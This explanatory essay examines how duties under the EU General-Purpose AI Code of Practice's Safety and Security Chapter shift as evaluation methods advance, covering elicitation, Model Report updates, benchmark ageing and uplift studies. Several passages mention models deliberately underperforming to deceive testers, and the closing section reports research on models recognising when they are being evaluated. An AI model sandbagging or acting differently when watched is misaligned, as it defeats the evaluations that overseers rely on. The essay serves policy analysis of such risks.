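# Updating the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as evaluation science advances

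## What the Code is and how it sits under the AI Act

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet certain duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission states in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the third, the Safety and Security Chapter, is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Those providers have to look for large-scale dangers in their models, test for them, and decide whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. The Chapter's wording has not changed since July 2025, but testing methods and the list of dangers that researchers take seriously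 have, so it matters how far a provider's duties can change while the text stays the same.

### Which models the Chapter concerns

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission gives two signs of such a model in its answers to questions about its guidelines on the term. The first is training that used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the second is the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video.

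Many models meet that description, but few of them carry "systemic risk". *Article 55*, a page in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, gives the legal definition. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the products and services that companies build on the model. The risk from a model that let an amateur make a nerve agent would probably qualify, but the risk of petty fraud with a chatbot's help probably would not, because much weaker models allow it too.

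Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses training compute as a rough proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate further models. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties that apply to these models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the official text, they warned that by some estimates hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

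Article 55 places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack. The article does not specify which risks to examine, how thoroughly to test for them, or how much risk is acceptable.

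### A voluntary way to meet a compulsory duty

The Code supplies that detail. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the Code adequate for this purpose. A provider that declines to sign has the same duties under Article 55 but must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them.

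In practice, the two routes differ mostly in how much a company has to explain. For companies that adhere to the Code, the European Commission (2025) says it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it. Other companies must report the measures they have taken and explain why those measures suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

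Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. Under Article 55(2), only harmonised standards carry a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company which follows them is following the law. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described this presumption as the Code's main attraction, which seems to be a mistake. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, also limits the presumption to standards, and notes that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. For now, the Code is the only ready-made tool for showing compliance, but it gives signatories less legal protection than a standard would.

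CSET also expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, as the original Article 56 allowed. Adoption would have given the Code general validity across the EU. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council removed this power when they rewrote the relevant paragraph of Article 56 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Code remains voluntary, and a company that signs it may withdraw at any time.

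Independent experts, rather than Commission officials or the companies, led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter. The Commission appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs, and they had backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking. They spent nine months on the chapter, with several rounds of comment from providers, civil society and other experts.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Safety and Security Chapter applies to fewer of them, because a provider without a systemic-risk model can limit itself to the Article 53 duties on documentation and copyright. xAI signed only the Safety and Security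 Chapter, so it must show its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

### From a list of risks to a report

The Safety and Security Chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, has ten commitments, each with more detailed measures, followed by a glossary and four appendices. A signatory first writes a Framework, which describes how it will assess and mitigate systemic risks across all its models. Each new model then goes through a series of steps before release.

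It begins by identifying risks. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks": help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks; loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The company must also search for other risks, working from five broad types that correspond to the harms in the legal definition. It then develops scenarios for each risk it identifies. A cyber offence scenario might have a criminal gang of ordinary skill using the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write code that exploits it.

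The company then begins the analysis by gathering information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident records, research papers and forecasts. It evaluates the model and, with some exceptions, must also have qualified outside evaluators test it. It works out how the scenario could lead to real harm, and estimates how probable and how severe that harm is. The estimate may be a figure, a range or a word such as "moderate". In practice the steps overlap, because a scenario shapes the tests and a surprising test result can lead the company to revisit its scenarios.

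Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its Framework must already define risk tiers for each specified risk. These must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The company applies the tiers with a safety margin, which must account for, among other things, the possibility that tests missed some of what the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The company sets the tiers itself, and CSET observes that firms may differ in how much risk they tolerate, but each firm must set its tiers before it sees the results.

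Last, the company gives the AI Office a Model Report, which contains the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim report. The public sees a summary at most. The company must update the report when something materially undermines its reasoning, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

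### What a test can miss

Most of this chain depends on model evaluation, meaning tests of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. An evaluation may be a set of exam questions, a practical task, an attempt by experts to provoke bad behaviour, or a study of how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. The result always depends on both the model and elicitation, the Chapter's term for how well the testers draw out the model's abilities.

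Suppose a company gives its model twenty small programs, each with a hidden security flaw, and asks it to write a working attack on each. The model sees only the text of the programs and cannot run anything. Four of its attacks succeed, so the company puts it in a low tier. An outside tester then repeats the test but gives the same model a command line and an hour for each program. The model can now launch an attack, read the error message and try again, and fifteen attacks succeed. The model is no more capable than before, but the first test measured it under conditions in which no attacker would use it.

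Under Appendix 3.2 of the Chapter, signatories must minimise the risk of such under-elicitation, using techniques that are at least state of the art. They must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. As a fixed minimum, the elicitation must match both what the misusers in the scenario could manage and the setting in which the company expects people to use the model, including tools. The test without a command line fails the first requirement, since any criminal gang has one, and very likely fails the second.

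It is not obvious when elicitation is complete. A week for each program, better tools, or some extra training on similar tasks might raise the score from fifteen to eighteen. Testers can therefore argue that a model is unable to do something, but they can't demonstrate it the way they can demonstrate an ability.

### When the duties apply

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code came out. For the first year the Commission had no power to fine these providers. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply under Article 111(3), which is cited in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

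These dates did not change when the 2026 amendments postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council amended parts of Articles 111 and 113, which set the Act's timetable, but not the provisions on general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), also found no suspension or deferral of the duties on those models.

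### Words, interpretation and practice

One way the Code could change is through new wording. For example, to change the rule that a test must match the model's expected use, someone would redraft Appendix 3.2, perhaps to require a minimum number of hours per task. The European Commission would then share the new text with signatories and invite them to sign it.

The interpretation of the Chapter could change even if its text did not. In the recitals at its head, Signatories accept that they will read the Chapter in light of its purpose and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If the AI Office announced that the expected use of a programming model includes leaving it to work unattended for several days, the announcement would therefore change what Signatories have to do.

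The practice could also change. If researchers find a better way to equip a model with tools and other laboratories adopt it, "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation will mean a more demanding test than it did a year earlier, even though no official has redrafted or announced anything. A company that runs last year's test in good faith may then have fallen short of its commitment, and nobody may be able to say exactly when that happened.

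## "State of the art": a duty that changes without an amendment

The Chapter requires more of a company's tests as the science advances because of how its glossary defines "state of the art". In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, the term means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept, at any given time, as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Neither definition names a particular method, so the methods they cover can change without an amendment to the text.

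Suppose most providers test for cyber offence by giving the model a command line and an hour for each task. If they regard that as the best method, it is best practice. Then a university group shows that several copies of a model, working in parallel and sharing notes, find many more flaws than one copy does. Testing with several copies is now part of the state of the art, even if no provider has adopted it yet.

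An "appropriate" method is one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer. For a model that can barely program, an hour of testing with a command line might be enough. The official text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, narrows this freedom somewhat. In recital (a), signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

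### Where the higher standard applies

| Step | Provision | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing risk scenarios | Measure 2.2 | Appropriate |
| Evaluating the model | Measure 3.2 | At least state of the art |
| Modelling how a scenario leads to harm | Measure 3.3 | At least state of the art |
| Estimating probability and severity | Measure 3.4 | At least state of the art |
| Eliciting the model's abilities | Appendix 3.2 | At least state of the art |
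| Testing whether safeguards work | Appendix 3.3 | At least state of the art |
| Setting risk tiers and the safety margin | Measure 4.1 | Appropriate |
| Keeping the Framework current | Measure 1.3 | At least state of the art |

The "state of the art" standard applies to nearly all of the measuring, while the scenarios and the result at which a company must stop need only be "appropriate". If a company's next cyber tier begins at 18 successful attacks out of 20, it must use the best available methods to count those attacks, but it can choose 18 rather than 12 as the threshold if it can justify that choice. Scientific progress can therefore change a model's score much more easily than it can change the threshold.

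A method at the forefront must also be sound. Appendix 3.1 requires three qualities of every evaluation in a full assessment. Internal validity means the result is accurate under the test conditions, which requires, for example, a large enough sample and questions that were not in the training data. External validity means the result fairly indicates how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A technique that a laboratory announced last week, after trying it on one model and nine tasks, may be at the forefront without meeting these requirements, so a short delay in adopting it may be justified.

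### The floor under elicitation

Whatever the state of the art is, Appendix 3.2 requires at a minimum that elicitation match both the relevant misusers and the expected context of use.

Testers have to be able to do about as much as the misusers in the company's own scenario. If the scenario involves a well-funded group that could spend a month fine-tuning the model (giving it extra training for a particular task), the testers need roughly the same ability. A company that writes scenarios only about amateurs therefore has to meet a lower minimum. The general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation still applies, but this minimum is the easiest part of the rule to check.

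The expected context includes products that the company is planning or considering. It also includes what others have built on similar models, if the company knows about it and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. When a rival launches an assistant that works unattended for several days, every signatory with a similar model may have to test how it performs in that use, even without a scientific advance.

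The condition about misusers often matters little for loss of control, because in many scenarios the danger comes from the model itself. In those scenarios, the company depends on the expected context and on a separate duty in the same appendix to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. What that duty requires changes with the state of the art, both in detecting models that underperform on purpose and in preventing them from doing so.

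### How a new method becomes a duty to act

Changes in the state of the art affect new models first, because a company must complete a full assessment before each release. The evaluations in that assessment must be state of the art when the company runs them, so a method published in March counts toward the standard for a model released in May.

Measure 7.6 is the main provision for models already on the market. It requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. Point (5) in the list of examples covers developments that materially undermine the external validity of earlier tests, developments that materially improve the state of the art in evaluation methods, and other reasons to think the assessment materially inaccurate. The signatory must then repeat the full assessment,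 although it may keep the parts that are still appropriate.

Measure 1.3 sets a slower cycle for the Framework. A signatory must assess it every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to doubt that the Framework is adequate or that the signatory is following it. The signatory must then make any update without undue delay and log what changed and why.

The safety margin in Measure 4.1 must allow in advance for under-elicitation, for improvements in the model after the assessment, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If a company's earlier tests had regularly missed a fifth of the capabilities its models later showed, a margin of 2% would be hard to defend.

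Finally, Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of their reasons for choosing a particular method whenever they rely on it to show that they follow the Chapter, and to give those reasons to the AI Office if it asks. They need not keep the reasons in one file. In June, for example, the AI Office could ask a company why it was still using January's test, and a company that had not considered the question would struggle to answer well.

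### A Model Report in January, a better method in March

Suppose a company releases a model on 15 January and gives the AI Office its Model Report the same day. In the cyber test, the model wrote working attacks on 13 of 20 programs. The next tier begins at 18, and the company keeps a safety margin of three, so it treats any score of 15 or more as reaching that tier. On 10 March, a university group publishes the method with parallel copies, which adds four or five successful attacks on three comparable models.

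Thirteen plus four is 17, which is inside the margin. The paper is about other models, so it doesn't prove anything about this one, but "reasonable grounds to believe" requires less than proof. The company therefore almost certainly owes an update.

The deadline is much harder to determine. Measure 7.6 allows "a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the grounds. Awareness might begin when one of its researchers reads the paper, or when a quick trial shows the same effect on the company's own model. Appendix 3.4 suggests how long the work might take, since it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If the company starts at once, it finishes the new test in early April, and it might need until early May to redo the risk estimate and get internal approval. It then has five business days to send the update to the AI Office. A company that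 had done nothing by September would struggle to call that reasonable, but the text does not settle whether late June would be too late.

The six-month update rule does not close this gap. It would normally require an update by 15 July, but a company is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has) have not changed since the last report. Here the model has not changed since January, and only the measurement has improved. The next fixed date is 15 January of the following year, when the Framework assessment is due, but that assessment concerns the company's general procedures.

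If the new test does give 17, Measure 4.2 requires the company, in addition to writing a report, to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and then assess it again. The result could also affect smaller models, because the Chapter lets a company skip some steps for a model that is no riskier than a reference model it has already assessed. If the January model was the reference and loses that status, the company has six months to find another reference model or carry out the steps it skipped.

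If the model had scored only 4 in January, the new method might bring it to 9, still far below 15. The state of the art would have materially improved, but the company's conclusion would stand. On what seems the better reading, the company must then check whether its conclusion still holds and record why, but does not have to redo the report. Point (5) lists such an improvement among the grounds for an update, which suggests that the company must make one anyway. However, these grounds are examples of reasons to believe that the company's justification no longer holds. The phrase about "other reasons" to think the assessment inaccurate also implies that a better method matters because it may reveal an inaccuracy. The glossary has no definition of "materially" that would settle the question.

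A careful company could have decided this in January. The Model Report must already state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would fail, and the company could have included the publication of any method that adds two or more attacks out of 20 on comparable models. A stated condition coming true is itself a listed ground for an update, so there would be much less to argue about.

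### Who decides where the forefront is

The company first decides which updates its framework needs to remain state of the art, and the person who decides need not be a scientist. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal team makes this decision, working with other teams. Technical leaders may propose changes, and two boards oversee material ones.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, expected the AI Office to update the term's meaning "every now and then". The Chapter sets out no procedure for this. The AI Office could issue guidance, which signatories have agreed to follow when they interpret the text. Without guidance, it would have to argue each case from the research literature, against a company that knows its own model better than the Office does.

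Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations to be both standardised and state of the art, but by the time a test is standardised it is seldom at the forefront. A provider that has not signed the Code could reasonably defend a well-established test on that basis. A signatory would find this harder, because the Code's glossary places the state of the art beyond what providers already accept.

Best practice is easier to document. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a 2025 report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, collects passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies and sets them beside the measures in a draft of the Chapter. It gives a baseline for showing that a method goes further, though it does not judge compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar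 comparison for eight companies and Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, it records flexible limits on how much text the model could process in cyber tests, and CBRN results from tests that allowed the model five attempts. Such comparisons depend on what companies choose to publish, so a company that has good methods but reports little about them will look worse than it is.

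### Methods that nobody has published

A company can rely on its own unpublished method. The definition of "state of the art" does not mention publication, and the Chapter expressly allows methods that go beyond the state of the art. The company must still justify its choice under Measure 10.1 and show that its results are reproducible, which it can do by securely giving the AI Office the code and data.

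It is less clear whether one company's secret method raises the standard for everyone else, since a rival can hardly be at fault for not using a method it has never heard of. In Commission v United Kingdom, a 1997 case on EU product liability law, the Court of Justice held that "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" includes the most advanced knowledge, whatever the industry's usual practice, but only if that knowledge was accessible when the product went into circulation. The phrase was part of a defence against paying damages, so the ruling does not bind anyone's reading of the Code, but the same limit would make sense here.

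A company might have a strong elicitation method in-house but test with a weaker one. Perhaps its product team has found a way to get far better work out of the model, while its safety team uses last year's set-up. The company would probably be in breach, because it has to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and match its elicitation to the uses it is planning or considering, which would include whatever the product team has in mind. Google DeepMind makes a related point in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), noting that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into assessing risk. It does not expect this for research on AI itself, so there it may use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work, alongside formal tests.

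### Is the definition circular?

Best practice is what providers accept as best, and the state of the art is what goes beyond that. A critic could object that this lets companies set the standard by which the AI Office judges them. If they all settle for short, cheap tests, those become best practice, and a slightly longer test counts as state of the art. There is some reason to worry. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in July 2026 by a group that tracks corporate safety policies, argues that companies assess themselves against standards they wrote, and that those standards are largely inadequate. It also reports a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a launch. Its evidence is about companies' own frameworks rather than the Code's glossary, but best practice depends on what these same companies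 accept.

The objection succeeds against best practice, but only partly against the state of the art. The definition of state of the art requires a method to be at the forefront of research as well as beyond best practice, and a slightly longer test may meet only the second condition. That research includes work by universities, government institutes and independent testers, which providers do not control. The minimum conditions in Appendix 3.2 also weaken the objection, because they depend partly on what criminals are able to do, which providers cannot set by agreement. Recital (i) weakens it further by tying interpretation to the Chapter's purpose, which would be defeated if every provider could comply by agreeing to do little.

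Purposive interpretation also supports treating the best available method as sufficient until a better one appears. A literal reading of the definition leads to an odd result. If by December every provider has adopted the method with parallel copies and regards it as the best there is, the method will have become best practice. Since the state of the art goes beyond best practice, the method would no longer meet the standard, even though nobody has found a better one. The Chapter would then require companies to use a method that does not exist.

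Incentives are a harder problem. A company that publishes a more powerful way to elicit dangerous abilities raises the standard for all signatories, and may have to retest its own models. In recital (f), signatories recognise that the Chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art. They also recognise that a more efficient method with equal or better safety outcomes counts as an advance and deserves consideration for wider use. This gives companies much more reason to share a method that makes testing cheaper than one that makes testing slower and the results more alarming.

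### The comparison with medical devices

EU law on medical devices uses a similar phrase. Under a 1993 directive, manufacturers had to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they made a device safe, and they still must under the Medical Device Regulation that replaced it. In 2020 guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of experts from the member states, explained this as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology and medicine, which need not be the most advanced solution. For example, a maker of insulin pumps does not have to copy a technique that a single research hospital is trying out.

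In device law, the state of the art is close to what the Code calls best practice, except that doctors and scientists help determine it along with manufacturers. In the Code, "state of the art" means something more demanding and harder to define.

Device makers also get more help working out what the phrase requires. Harmonised standards define much of it. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the maker's evidence before the device goes on sale, and can refuse a certificate if the evidence is out of date. The 2017 Regulation also introduced safety reports that makers of higher-risk devices had to update at least once a year, even if the device had not changed. AI providers have no harmonised standard yet and need no certificate before a release. The exemption for unchanged models also weakens their regular updates in cases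 where a better test would matter.

### How signatories have read the term

Judging by what they published ahead of enforcement, companies seem to treat the state of the art mainly as a description of what they already do. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep one document for legal compliance and another for their own policy. Anthropic describes its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practices should be, even where that goes beyond current regulation. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers its legal duties, and Anthropic wrote when announcing it in December 2025 that it largely evolved from practices the company had followed for years. OpenAI likewise designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

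This division is a little strange. If the Code requires work at the forefront of research, a company should have little room to do better in its voluntary policy. One innocent explanation is that the documents differ in scope. OpenAI points out, for example, that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. But "baseline" is still an odd word for a standard that by definition lies beyond common practice. Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind has no separate compliance document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes this but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

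The published accounts of elicitation are more encouraging. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better techniques may be developed. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is how a safety margin ought to work. Google DeepMind seeks to test models with the computing time and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) that people are likely to use with them, much as Appendix 3.2 requires. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below its main capability levels, in case a model reaches one of those levels before the next full assessment.

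Neither company's document would clearly require it to revisit the January model after the March paper. OpenAI lists further training, riskier uses and serious incidents as examples of when it would update a Model Report, but does not mention better evaluation methods. It will decide every six months whether to update the report, and sees no need to if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exemption does not include the word "materially". Google DeepMind retests mainly in response to new versions of a model, and new research is one input to its yearly framework review. These gaps may be smaller than they look, because OpenAI offers its list only as examples and its document is a public summary of a Framework that the AI Office can read in full.

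Outside assessments are mostly unfavourable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the EU and US deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides. A framework can also cover the topics in the Chapter without being state of the art. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, drew mainly on the Chapter to write its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, and states that it does not believe the result is state of the art.

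Harmful manipulation is the clearest case of a signatory falling short of the Code. Because it is one of the four specified risks, signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations for it, estimate the risk and define measurable tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and publishes no tiers. It lists the other three specified risks among those whose severity and probability it currently estimates, but not this one. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these dangers better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but the Chapter requires both. The science is young for Google DeepMind too, but it has defined a critical capability level for harmful manipulation.

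## How evaluation methods have changed since the Code was written

A duty to keep up with the state of the art demands more of a company the faster the state of the art moves. It has moved a great deal since July 2025, and some of the clearest numbers concern elicitation. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, using the test's standard set-up. The same model scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, so the change of set-up added nearly 30 points. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted both figures from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). According to his review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, that model scored 79% on the standard set-up, so which company's model looks stronger depends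 on which Astra score is used.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model learns something unfamiliar, not any systemic risk. But if a cyber test behaved the same way, the Chapter's rules would work fairly well. The elicitation rule would push the company towards the stronger set-up. Measure 7.3 would also require the company to compare scores across evaluation settings in its Model Report, so the AI Office would see both figures.

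The Chapter has no rule for comparisons between companies. A company testing its own model's capabilities needs the best set-up for that model, but a regulator comparing two companies' models needs the same set-up for both. Two signatories can each follow Appendix 3.2 and still send the AI Office results that cannot be compared.

### How long a benchmark stays useful

When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and frontier models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Eight months later, the best score was 100%. A company that had defined a risk tier in March as "50% on this test" would have thought the tier was a long way off, but would have reached it before its first yearly Framework assessment.

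Other benchmarks have aged less dramatically. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium introduced a much harder exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), because models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. The SimpleBench team, whose test has over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, has struck out the sentence on its website that said people outperformed every model. The human score was 83.7%, and the best model in that sentence had 81.9%. Only nine people took the test, so their lead was never very secure.

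An old test can still confirm that a model has an ability, but once every model passes, the test no longer shows how much more any of them can do.

The words "at least state-of-the-art" address much of this, because a company could hardly defend a test on which every recent model scores 97%. The rule that at least one risk tier must remain unreached also helps, because a company whose top tier is a perfect benchmark score needs a new tier, and probably a new test, once its model reaches that score. However, the Chapter doesn't say when a benchmark is too old to use, and no body is responsible for retiring old ones.

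### A proposal to renew the tests every six months

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that static safety benchmarks will become obsolete as models advance. It suggests that authorities should probably update them every six months, as others had recommended for capability benchmarks, with the help of a standing group of experts from several fields. Judging by ARC-AGI-3, six months is about right, or perhaps slightly too long.

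The study is mainly about which models should count as carrying systemic risk. Vanschoren proposes two triggers. One is general capability, measured with a set of general benchmarks. The other is a model's tendency to cause particular harms, measured with safety benchmarks, since a model of moderate general ability may still give dangerous help with a cyberattack. Every model would first go through a cheap screening of its general abilities, with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. To save money, only models above a threshold, or ones meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, would go on to the expensive tests.

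The second trigger does not fit well with the AI Act, which defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most advanced models. A less capable model with harmful tendencies may be dangerous and still fall outside that definition. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which leaves some room for the second trigger, but safety benchmarks would then be evidence for a designation and could not replace the legal test.

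In practice, the second trigger would work worst for harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. Vanschoren found that benchmarks for these risks were at an early stage, while cyber benchmarks were quite mature. Vanschoren also noted that many safety benchmarks contain questions written by models, which can be unreliable. The study is an outside expert's opinion, based on the third draft of the Code, and does not represent the Commission's position. The final Code already lets better techniques replace existing tests, as Vanschoren requested.

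### Right once, or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models get easy questions right, whereas most benchmarks measure how often they get hard ones right. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

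The researchers then tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with repeated tries they could solve every question family. When a family counted as solved only if the model answered every variant correctly on every try, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

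These scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers picked questions that some model had failed. *HumanSightBench* (2026) offers a partial check, since its developers aimed to confirm that people could solve its 2,876 visual questions, independently of how models performed. On about 16% of the questions, all eight of the models they first tested still failed in all three runs.

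Whether an evaluation should focus on the best or the worst attempt depends on the risk. A criminal can run a model fifty times and keep the one attack that works, so a misuse test should look at the best of many attempts. A safeguard test should look at the failures. If a filter stops 98% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries fifty times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once, so it would be misleading for a company to report only the 98%.

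The Chapter addresses both cases. Its elicitation rule concerns the most a model can do, and Appendix 3.3 requires tests of safeguards under adversarial pressure. The glossary lists repeated runs under different conditions as one way to show internal validity, and Appendix 1.3 names "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk. But the Chapter doesn't specify how many runs are needed or whether the average, best or worst result counts. A company must describe how it scored each evaluation, so the AI Office can at least find out which result it used.

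### A human study of last year's models

For biological risk, the most direct evidence comes from human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance easily explains.

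This is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people finished in either group that the study could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced novices' chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

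The models were also about eight months old when the results came out in February 2026, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A signatory can cite the trial as part of the model-independent information it has to gather, but the external validity requirement should prevent it from using a study of mid-2025 models to show what a late-2026 model can do for a novice.

It will not produce a newer study, though, because Measure 3.2 names human uplift studies only as one example of a suitable method, alongside question sets and red-teaming (attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour). A company can choose the quicker methods and has good reason to, because a fast test of the current model may be more informative than a careful trial of its predecessor. To insist on a human uplift study, the AI Office would have to argue that the state of the art for this risk includes one, and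 that a company planning a release should have started it months earlier.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) checked whether models can tell the difference by asking them to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

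Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. It may have noticed more often, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

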